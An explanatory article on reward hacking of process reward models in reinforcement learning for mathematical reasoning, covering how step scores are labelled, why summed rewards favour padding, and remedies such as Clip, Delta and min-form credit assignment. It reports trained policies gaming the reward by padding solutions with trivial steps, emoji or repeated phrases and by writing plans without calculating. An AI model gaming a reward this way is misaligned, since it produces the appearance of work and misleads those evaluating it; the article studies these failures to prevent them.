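# Reward hacking of process reward models and min-form credit assignment

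## Process reward models: what they score and how accurately

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually for correctness. The solutions come from a large language model, which usually works through a mathematics problem line by line before it answers. Researchers built PRMs because checking only the final answer misses faulty working that happens to reach the right result, and doesn't show where a wrong solution failed. They use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A language model trained this way can learn to write steps that score well but do not solve the problem. As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues proposed min-form credit assignment in April 2025, which values a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of by the total of its step scores. How well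 any such remedy works depends on what PRMs measure and how often they are wrong.

### The basic terms

Take a small problem. Pens cost 3 dollars each. Ana buys four and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? A language model might write:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars.
3. The answer is 8.

Each line is a step. Most work in the field puts a step boundary at every blank line, as *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out. The model that writes the solution therefore also determines how many steps it has. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a rule for choosing the next step from the problem and the steps so far.

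A verifiable reward scores this solution by a rule, giving 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if not. An outcome reward model is a trained model that gives one score to the whole solution. A PRM takes the problem and the steps up to the current one and returns a score for that step, say 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for the three lines above.

Now suppose the policy writes that four pens cost 4 × 3 = 13 dollars, that the change is 20 − 13 = 8 dollars, and that the answer is 8. The two errors cancel, so the verifiable reward is still 1. A good PRM would give the first two steps low scores, say 0.3 and 0.4, and perhaps give 0.9 to the last, which only repeats a number that happens to be right.

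Training needs one more quantity, the return: the total reward credited to a step, counted from that step to the end of the solution. In the usual form it is a sum,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗrₙ,

where rₜ is the score of step t, n is the number of steps, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1 the first step of the sound solution has a return of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. The first step of the flawed one has 1.6. The advantage is the return minus a baseline, roughly what the policy usually earns from that point. If the baseline is 2.0, the sound first step has an advantage of 0.6 and training makes it more likely, while the flawed one has −0.4 and becomes less likely.

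Credit assignment is the rule that decides how much of a result each step is held responsible for. With a verifiable reward alone and no discount, every step of both solutions has a return of 1, so "4 × 3 = 13" earns as much credit as "4 × 3 = 12". In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) attribute the difficulty of credit assignment to the sparsity of this reward, which arrives only at the end. Step scores, if accurate, provide the missing signal at each step.

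A PRM's scores are never entirely right, because they are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this takes the form of reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward in ways that don't serve the reward's purpose. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the trained reward rises while the true objective falls. Under the broader definition, a policy that collects extra reward for useless text is hacking even if its answers get no worse.

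### Choosing among solutions, and training on the scores

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions to a problem and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A PRM gives many scores per solution, so the program needs a rule for combining them. The minimum is 0.8 for the sound pen solution and 0.3 for the flawed one. The product is 0.648 for the sound solution and 0.108 for the flawed one, and it falls with every extra step that scores below 1. The last score is 0.9 for both, so it can't be used to choose between them.

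Best-of-N selection leaves the policy fixed, so an error in the PRM matters only if one of the N solutions contains a step that the PRM overrates. If one solution in 10,000 contains such a step, it will appear among the eight solutions in best-of-8 selection for about one problem in 1,250, and the damage is one badly chosen answer.

Training on the scores changes how often the scorer's errors occur, whereas selection samples them at their natural rate. When the same rare step appears in one of the policy's many solutions, it receives a large advantage and becomes more likely. The next batch contains more of it, and each further update pushes the same way. Pan and colleagues give a second reason for the difference. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and any reward model has learned from a tiny part of them. A policy in training moves steadily away from that part,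 so the reward model has to extrapolate. *VeriGate* (2026) concludes that policies optimized directly on PRM outputs can exploit systematic artifacts in the scorer, which makes a PRM risky as the main reward.

### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from example solutions whose steps carry labels, and there are three common sources of labels.

Human annotators are the oldest source of step labels. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label the steps of mathematical solutions and released the labels as PRM800K. The labels are good, but most groups cannot afford to collect them.

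A cheaper way is to use a strong language model as a judge. It checks the solution paragraph by paragraph and stops at the first error, since later steps may depend on that error.

Monte Carlo labels require problems with known answers but no judge. A language model writes several completions from a given step, and the step's label is based on how often they reach the right answer. Math-Shepherd, a method and dataset that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, made this approach popular. With eight completions, a soft label is the fraction that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if any succeed and 0 if all fail.

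Such a label measures the chance of future success, so it can be wrong about whether the step itself is correct. After the line "4 × 3 = 13" in the earlier example, a capable model may notice the mistake, recompute and arrive at 8, and the wrong step then gets a label of 1. On a hard problem, a correct step gets 0 when the completing model cannot finish the solution. A stronger completing model makes the second error less frequent but the first more frequent, because it recovers from more mistakes.

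A process reward model (PRM) is easy to confuse with a value model, the reinforcement learning term for a model that predicts future success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the step score as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat this as the central shortcoming of PRMs because they measure whether a step could lead to the answer, not whether the step is correct in an absolute sense.

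### What the Qwen team found in January 2025

The fullest comparison of the label types is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained PRMs on different labels and tested each model in two ways.

The first test was best-of-8 on seven mathematics benchmarks. It kept the solution with the highest product of step scores and checked only the final answer.

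ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, tests whether a process reward model (PRM) can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. It has 3,400 cases, each a problem with a solution written by a language model, in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step or found none (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *R-PRM*). The problems come from four collections that range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). A PRM's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). A harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low, so a PRM can't score well by approving everything. In the Qwen tests, one PRM passed 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located the error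 in only 4% of the flawed ones, which gave it an F1 of 7.7.

| Labels used for training | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The PRM trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo samples was the best at choosing solutions, but at finding errors it scored more than 16 points below the PRM trained on human labels. It fell behind on hard problems, scoring 19.4 against 50.7 on OlympiadBench, but led 74.0 to 68.2 on grade-school arithmetic.

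The reversal is only partial. The PRM trained on the older Math-Shepherd data came last on both tests, and the four PRMs' best-of-8 scores are within two points of each other. Majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers and uses no reward model, beat all four with a score of 66.2. So ProcessBench distinguishes these PRMs much more sharply than best-of-8 does.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in solutions that, like the second pen solution, reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. They read a sample of right-answer solutions by hand and found errors in many of them, more often on harder problems. A PRM gets a higher Best-of-N score for approving such solutions and a lower one for rejecting them. The team then tested whether PRMs could locate the error in the 521 ProcessBench cases of this kind. Every open PRM from other groups located it in under 30%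 of cases on average, and the best of the team's own comparison models, trained on the human labels, did so in 38.2%. The team's two released PRMs located it in 53.9% (the version with 7 billion parameters) and 58.1% (72 billion).

These averages weight the four collections equally, although one supplied only seven cases. Weighting each case equally widens the gap between the new PRMs and the rest. The 72-billion-parameter version rises to about 66%, while Skywork-PRM-7B, the best of the other groups' models, drops from 27.8% to about 17%. Even the best PRM in the study missed about a third of the errors in solutions with correct final answers.

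The team also checked which step in each solution scored lowest. In four PRMs (the two EurusPRM models, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), it was the final step in more than 40% of responses. The final step usually states the answer, and when step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, the lowest score largely determines which solution is selected. These PRMs had therefore shifted toward judging answers, as an outcome reward model does. This is hardly surprising for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, because the chance of success can be anywhere between 0 and 1 until the solution states its answer, and then becomes 0 or 1.

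The same reasoning explains which way of combining scores worked best. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, the minimum and the product did better than the last score, as expected if each score is the probability that a step is correct. For Monte Carlo PRMs, the last score did better, because each score is already a forecast for the whole solution, and multiplying several forecasts of one event makes little sense. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still multiplies the step scores of a Monte Carlo PRM (Math-Shepherd) in best-of-N selection.

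To address this, the team kept a training solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judge model agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this filtered data roughly matched one trained on all the judge labels. The PRMs they released, trained on filtered data with hard labels, scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best figures for open PRMs in early 2025.

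Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, and they list the best way to use PRMs for it as unexplored. Their results are good evidence about errors in the proxy and about a popular evaluation that hides them. Without a trained policy, however, the study provides no evidence about padding, in which a summed reward encourages a policy to add high-scoring but useless steps.

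### Accuracy in 2026

Scores on ProcessBench have since gone up, and the models have become much smaller. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) reached an F1 of 85.2 in September with a PRM of 4 billion parameters and only 3,200 training solutions. Their PRM, TIPS, writes out its reasoning, then a label for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depends only on the verdict, but the step labels also improve because checking the steps helps the model get the verdict right. In the same comparison, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3, as before, and two large general models given only a prompt, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, scored 79.4 and 79.3. OpenAI's o1-mini was still ahead at 87.9, a figure that already appears in the Qwen team's tables from January 2025. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and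 colleagues (2026) reached only 75.8 in November with a 14-billion-parameter PRM that also reads the steps after the one it scores.

ProcessBench has become a weak test of the top models, though. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that most long-reasoning models scored above 90 at detecting whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error, but near 80 at identifying the exact step. They compute F1 somewhat differently, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others. They attribute the ease of the test to its older solutions, which came from models that did not reason at length and made elementary mistakes. Wang and colleagues consider two of the four collections effectively saturated, and warn that the problems have been public long enough for a scorer to have been trained on them.

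PRMs are much less accurate on harder problems. For the Hard2Verify benchmark, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof, and had mathematicians grade all 1,860 steps. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 37.3 at finding the first error, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. The strongest PRMs in that 2025 evaluation scored between 35 and 60 at labelling every step. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues measured a far higher score, 83.9, for GPT-5.4, a general model. Full proofs at an advanced level are harder still to verify, and the best models in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) mostly score between 60 and 65.

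The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Weak verifiers on Hard2Verify failed because they marked nearly every step as correct. In *AdvancedMathBench*, the open model gpt-oss-120b accepted 95% of valid proofs but rejected only 32% of flawed ones for reasons that matched the experts'. Scoring bad steps too high is the worse error for reinforcement learning because it trains the policy to write more unsound or empty steps, whereas scoring a sound step too low steers the policy away from something harmless.

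## Why adding up step scores rewards unnecessary steps

Unnecessary steps can increase the total reward even when the PRM makes no mistakes. The line "20 is more than 12" is true, so a PRM that judged correctness perfectly would give it full marks, although it doesn't help solve the pen problem. If training adds up the step scores, the policy gets more reward for every such line.

The usual return, here called the sum-form return, adds up the scores of the current step and every later step. In a solution of n steps, with no discount (γ = 1) and every score between 0 and 1, the return at step t lies between 0 and n − t + 1. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this range depends on the number of steps as well as on the range of the scores. The policy decides how many steps to write, so it can raise its maximum return by writing more. A discount factor below 1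 limits the return to 1/(1 − γ), but with γ = 0.99 that limit is 100, far more than an ordinary solution earns. The paper's sum-form runs collapsed at training step 25.

### The scale of the scores

Adding a constant c to every step score doesn't change how the PRM ranks the steps, but it changes the total of an n-step solution by c × n. This makes no difference if all solutions have the same length. When lengths vary, a positive c favours long solutions and a negative c favours short ones.

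If a solution has five useful steps that score 0.95 each, its total is 4.75. Adding twenty trivial but true steps at 0.98 each raises the total to 24.35, about five times as much, for the same mathematics. Subtracting 1 from every score reverses the preference, even though the quality of the steps hasn't changed. The original solution now totals −0.25 and the padded one −0.65, while a solution with a single step that originally scored 0.80 beats both with −0.20.

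The baseline doesn't remove the incentive, because a solution with more padding than usual still has a positive advantage. As the policy pads more, the baseline rises, but a solution with even more padding still scores above it.

Averaging the scores instead of adding them limits the gain. In the example, the mean rises only from 0.95 to 0.974, and it can never pass 0.98 no matter how many trivial steps the policy adds. But any step that scores above the current mean still raises the mean. The gain is larger if the solution contains a bad step, because the added steps dilute its effect. If one of five steps is wrong, 80% are correct, and adding twenty correct steps raises that to 96%.

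Real PRMs make padding even easier because they also reward many false steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this partly to training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. Qwen-PRM-7B, one of the PRMs tested, correctly classified 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones.

### What happened when a policy trained on the sum

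The most direct evidence of padding comes from *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on mathematics problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The reward combined a verifiable reward for the final answer with scores from a PRM they had trained on Monte Carlo labels.

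The number of steps and the length of the solutions rose sharply, while individual steps shrank, eventually to single words and emoji. One sample solution, to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Much later it contained an emoji that scored 0.20 and the word "nothing", which scored 0.13. The PRM gave these later steps low scores, but the scores were still above zero, so each step added to the solution's return, which reached 146.42.

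After one epoch, a single pass through the training questions, the policy's accuracy on the MATH test set fell from 24.90% to 11.16% under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Training on the verifiable reward alone instead raised accuracy to 30.58%. Adding the score of an outcome reward model, which gives no additional reward for extra steps, resulted in 30.57% accuracy and left solution length about the same.

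The verifiable reward was probably too small to prevent this. In their main runs, Gao and colleagues gave each step score a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5. They don't restate the weights beside the sample, but they refer to those settings for the details of this first experiment, so the same weights probably apply. If so, six steps like "Understand pattern" add more to the return than a correct answer does, and so do forty steps as bad as "nothing". A correct answer would account for at most 3.4% of the sample's return of 146.42. Even with ten times the weight, it would equal only about a third of that return.

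In principle, the policy could have earned both rewards by solving each problem and then adding unnecessary steps. But when length alone makes the rewards for solutions to the same problem differ by dozens of points, a 5-point difference for the answer has little influence on which solutions training makes more likely.

### Length penalties and averages

To check that the reward itself favoured padding, the team altered a correct solution in three ways. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done." to the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence, which states the answer. The plain sum gave the solutions with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step far higher returns than the original.

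They ran the same test on two common remedies. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each step, and it too gave much higher returns to the first two kinds of padding. This is the constant c again, now negative. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the plain solution in the worked example totals 2.25 and the padded one 11.85. A step pays for itself as long as it scores above the penalty, and a penalty high enough to stop trivial steps at 0.98 would also make every useful step at 0.95 a loss. (The formula in the paper's appendix multiplies the penalty by the step number, although the text calls it constant. A penalty that grows in this way would eventually make further steps unprofitable, but only after some padding.)

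Length normalization divides each score by the number of steps, which turns the total into an average. Repeating a sentence raises that average whenever the sentence scores better than the rest of the solution. With enough repetitions of the final sentence, the padded solution ranked above the original under both the length penalty and length normalization.

Standardizing the scores (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation) only delayed the failure. The policy reached 29.66% after two epochs and fell to 12.36% by the fifth.

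Averaging remains in use. According to *PRPO* (2026), it is common practice to add the average step score to the outcome reward, and some training code adds a discounted sum instead. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, show what a policy can do with an average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM that writes out its judgement of each step, and used the reward

0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution).

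When rewarded with the sum of its step scores, the policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one number-base problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with additions such as "we need to understand the problem and the notation used". Both solutions reached the right answer, 70, but across the test problems this reward produced the least accurate of the four policies compared.

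Another of the four rewards had the opposite effect, and the policy put its whole solution into a single step when no step penalty was added. This reward scored each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, and credited each step with its own share plus the shares of all later steps. The last step of a correct ten-step solution therefore gets only a tenth of a point before normalization, while all the text in a correct one-step solution gets the full point. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists both behaviours, writing many correct but unnecessary steps and writing extremely few steps, as ways trained models exploit reward models without becoming more accurate.

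### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that stop extra steps from accumulating reward. Clip replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a chosen threshold. A step that scores above η earns 0, and a step below it earns a negative amount. No step earns anything positive, so adding one can never raise the total. At η = 0.95, both versions of the worked example total 0. At η = 0.99, the plain solution totals −0.20 and the padded one −0.40, so padding now has a cost. The emoji that scored 0.20 would lose 0.79.

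Clip discards all differences between steps that score above η. Under Clip, a step can also lower the total reward but never raise it, so a high threshold favours solutions with few steps. The policy therefore needs the verifiable reward as an incentive to write out its working.

Delta subtracts the score of the next step from the score of the current one. For a solution of n steps, the new rewards are

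- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for each step k before the second-to-last,
- rₙ₋₁ for the second-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step, which the verifiable reward already covers.

Add these up from step k onwards and the intermediate scores cancel:

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + (rₙ₋₂ − rₙ₋₁) + rₙ₋₁ = rₖ.

A solution's total is therefore r₁, the score of its first step. In the plain example, the fourth step earns 0.95 and the others earn 0. In the padded version, the fifth step earns 0.95 − 0.98 = −0.03, the second-to-last earns 0.98 and the others earn 0, so both versions total 0.95.

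| Rule | Five useful steps | With twenty trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.75 | 24.35 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.974 |
| Sum with a penalty of 0.5 per step | 2.25 | 11.85 |
| Clip, η = 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip, η = 0.99 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The cancellation also means that Delta credits each step with its own score and ignores later step scores, as if the discount factor for step scores were 0. A trivial step scored 0.98 still earns slightly more than a useful one scored 0.95, but writing more trivial steps doesn't increase that 0.03 advantage. With a correct answer worth 5 points, a 0.6-percentage-point increase in the chance of answering correctly is enough to offset it.

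Both repairs stopped the collapse. On the MATH test set, Clip reached 30.30% and Delta 30.68%. Applying Clip and then Delta reached 31.44%, which is 0.86 percentage points above the 30.58% from the verifiable reward alone, with no PRM. By comparison, the verifiable reward alone added 5.68 points to the untrained model's score.

The pattern was similar on the other five models, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, the combined repair changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points relative to the verifiable reward when the models always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding). When they sampled their answers instead, it raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the algebra of the sum applies to a policy of any size.

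### Later results

The same failure appeared a year later in a larger model. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an undiscounted sum of PRM scores in *Linking Process to Outcome*, this time with no verifiable reward. The reward climbed quickly, the model's responses became almost entirely repetitive, and accuracy fell. One response to a question about an arithmetic sequence ended by repeating "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over.

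Their remedy is to reward each step with log(1 − h), where h is the model's estimate of the probability that the step goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right. This reward is never above 0, so, as with Clip, extra steps can't raise the total. The zero point is no longer arbitrary, because the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. If 1 − h is 0.95 for the useful steps in the worked example and 0.98 for the trivial ones, the plain solution totals −0.26 and the padded one −0.66. The policy trained this way scored 77.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 71.6% for training with an ordinary PRM and 76.2% for training with verifiable rewards alone.

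*VeriGate* still adds up the later step scores, but only for problems on which every sampled answer is wrong, since the verifiable reward can't rank those solutions. When the team removed this restriction and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the step scores alone, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 41.6% to 34.0%, below the 39.8% achieved with verifiable rewards alone. The experiment does not show how much of the drop was due to unnecessary steps.

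*VeriGate* also proves that adding the same constant to every return leaves its advantages unchanged, and presents this as protection against a common kind of reward hacking. This does not protect against padding, because adding a constant c to every step score in an n-step solution adds c × (n − t + 1) to the return of step t, and that amount differs between steps and between solutions of different lengths.

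*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports similar behaviour outside mathematical problem solving. A model that earned process reward for writing critiques began to repeat identical ones, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Pan and colleagues still list Clip and Delta among the remedies for repetition and excess length, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies the idea behind Clip to models that use software tools. Each tool call receives a reward of −1 or 0, so the policy cannot build up credit by making more calls.

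A simpler option is to phase the step scores out. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing model trained with a constant weight on its process reward kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. After the 30th update, its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The model then averaged 0.568 on the first three task types, compared with 0.559 when trained on the outcome alone.

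## Min-form credit assignment: the method and its results

Clip and Delta adjust the step scores but still add them up. Min-form credit assignment replaces the sum with the minimum, so a solution's value is the score of its worst step. Cheng and colleagues built it into a training method called PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

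### The argument from best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection commonly reduces a solution's step scores to their minimum, because one false step makes a chain of reasoning unsound. Ordinary training instead maximizes the sum of the scores. Cheng and colleagues think this mismatch is why PRMs help when choosing solutions but do damage in training. They propose training to maximize the expected value of min(r₁, …, rₙ). This prevents what Pan and colleagues call compensation, where a few high-scoring steps can make up for a wrong one in the sum.

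According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, however, Lightman and colleagues found little difference in selection results between the minimum and the product. In the first write-up of the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) give two practical reasons for avoiding the product. It shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows, and it can't handle negative scores, because two bad steps would multiply to a positive number.

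The analogy with selection goes only so far, because a policy in training can learn to exploit a rule that works well for selection.

### A return for each step

If step w has the lowest score, the min-form return is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w.

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and every later step gets 0. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led the policy to the worst step, while the later ones can't change the minimum. In the pen problem, the sound solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so its returns are 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The flawed solution has scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, so its returns are 0.3, 0 and 0.

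To keep the training code simple, Cheng and colleagues left its summing in place and reweighted the scores first. Each score rᵢ becomes

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

where T is a temperature. The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the lowest scores, so the total for a solution is an average that leans toward its worst step. As T approaches 0, the worst step takes all the weight and the ordinary undiscounted sum gives exactly the min-form return. As T grows, the total approaches the plain average.

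The team's main experiments used T = 0.1. This setting matches the minimum more closely when the scores are further apart. The sound pen solution gets returns of 0.84, 0.65 and 0.19 instead of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, because its scores differ by no more than the temperature.

### A worked example

The paper illustrates the method with a nine-step solution from training. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, but four of those six are wrong. This PRM can give negative scores, and it did so for all four wrong steps. The table gives the returns before any baseline is subtracted. The paper reports the values for the sum and for T = 1, and the last two columns are calculated from the same scores.

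| Step | Score | Sum | Min-form, T = 1 | Min-form, T = 0.1 | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
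| 7 (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 8 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |

Under sum-form credit assignment, the three planning steps get large positive returns even though the solution fails. Training on these returns makes planning more likely and calculation less likely.

At T = 1, every min-form return is negative, and the lowest belongs to step 5, the first error. Cheng and colleagues present this as a more rational way to assign credit. But their main experiments used T = 0.1, where the first five steps all get −0.66, so the first error gets no extra penalty. Step 6 is correct but gets the same −0.58 as step 7, which is wrong, and the wrong steps 8 and 9 get almost no penalty. The paper compares min-form with a verifiable reward, which also makes every step of a wrong solution less likely. At T = 0.1, min-form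 resembles a verifiable reward more closely than the paper's figure suggests, and it loses much of the step-by-step precision that motivates using a PRM.

Penalizing sound steps is a drawback. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first 34% of the steps were correct. The paper's rule gives a partial reward to the steps before the first error and nothing from the error onward, so steps 1 to 4 in the table would earn credit.

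Liu and colleagues also tested whether these correct openings were worth keeping, using 30 problems from the AIME 2025 competition. On eight problems where all 32 of the model's attempts had failed, it reached the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The model had up to 1,024 continuations per problem, so some of these successes may reflect the larger number of tries. They compared their rule with two PRM-based methods, neither of them min-form, that give every token in a solution the same reward.

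A minimum also makes the return depend on a single score. If a PRM wrongly gives 0.2 to the last line of the sound pen solution, the sum falls from 2.6 to 1.9, but the minimum falls from 0.8 to 0.2. *VeriGate* raises this objection against both the minimum and the product, but tested only the product, as one reward for the whole solution. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% when trained with verifiable rewards. But a 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same with both methods (61.0% and 61.7%).

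### What padding earns

In the earlier example, the policy adds twenty trivial steps, each with a reward of 0.98, to a solution with five useful steps, each with a reward of 0.95. The sum of the rewards rises from 4.75 to 24.35, while the exact minimum stays at 0.95. The softened minimum at T = 0.1 rises from 0.95 to 0.97, and adding more steps at 0.98 cannot raise it above 0.98.

A plain average gives almost the same values here, but not when the solution contains an error. If one of the five useful steps scores 0.2, adding the twenty trivial steps raises the average from 0.80 to 0.94 but the softened minimum only from 0.20 to 0.21, so padding can't hide the error.

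Min-form doesn't penalize padding either. At T = 0.1, the return is 0.73 for the first trivial step after the five useful ones and 0.04 for the last one. The baseline is small because Cheng and colleagues divide it by the maximum length of a solution (8,192 tokens) instead of the actual length. Most of the padding therefore keeps a positive advantage and becomes somewhat more likely, along with the rest of the solution. A verifiable reward has the same effect on padding in a correct solution.

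### The experiments

Cheng and colleagues trained three Alibaba models: the general model Qwen2.5-7B and the mathematics models Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The training set held about 8,000 problems from the three hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH. They trained their PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, which are of a kind that suits min-form credit assignment. The PRM scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a point above the Qwen team's PRM trained on the same labels.

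The team compared min-form with sum-form on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The sum-form runs collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had verifiable rewards. By step 80, they averaged about 30 on the test benchmarks, below the untrained model's 39.5. The team's training logs, *Logs of PURE*, show that by step 300 the process reward had risen while the verifiable reward had dropped to nearly zero.

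The policy had learned to plan without solving. In the paper's example, the model was asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. It wrote seven steps under neat headings, proposing to rewrite the terms with trigonometric identities, combine the constants and look for relationships between the angles. In the last step, it recommended adding up the results to get the final value. It never calculated anything, and the answer, 12, does not appear in its response.

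This differs from the emoji and repeated phrases that other sum-form policies produced. All seven steps are on topic, and none repeats another. The policy left out the calculation, where a PRM can find mistakes. The worked example shows why this omission is rewarded. Its planning steps scored between 0.75 and 0.99, while four of the six steps that carried out the plan scored below zero.

The min-form runs stayed stable for more than 200 steps, although the policy trained on PRM scores alone also began to exploit them at step 270. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on five competition-level benchmarks (MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23). All the PRM results use min-form.

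| Base model | Before training | Verifiable rewards only | PRM only | PRM plus verifiable rewards on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

PRM scores alone did about as well as verifiable rewards, and combining the two did best on all three models. The combination needed about 800 known answers instead of 8,000, but it also relied on a PRM trained on costly human step labels.

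The runs with a PRM matched the MATH-500 accuracy of runs with verifiable rewards alone in about 30% of the training steps. Computing time falls by less, because a 7-billion-parameter PRM has to score every solution. Min-form also worked with three other ways of estimating advantages, which performed similarly for the first 150 steps.

### How firm the results are

Most of the best-known gain comes from one small benchmark, AMC23. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beat verifiable rewards by an average of 5.0 points across five benchmarks. AMC23, where the scores were 82.5 and 60.0, accounts for 4.5 of those points. Its scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so the gap is nine problems. The average lead on the other four benchmarks is only 0.6 points. The other two base models provide better evidence, because the combination leads by more than 3 points on both even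 without AMC23.

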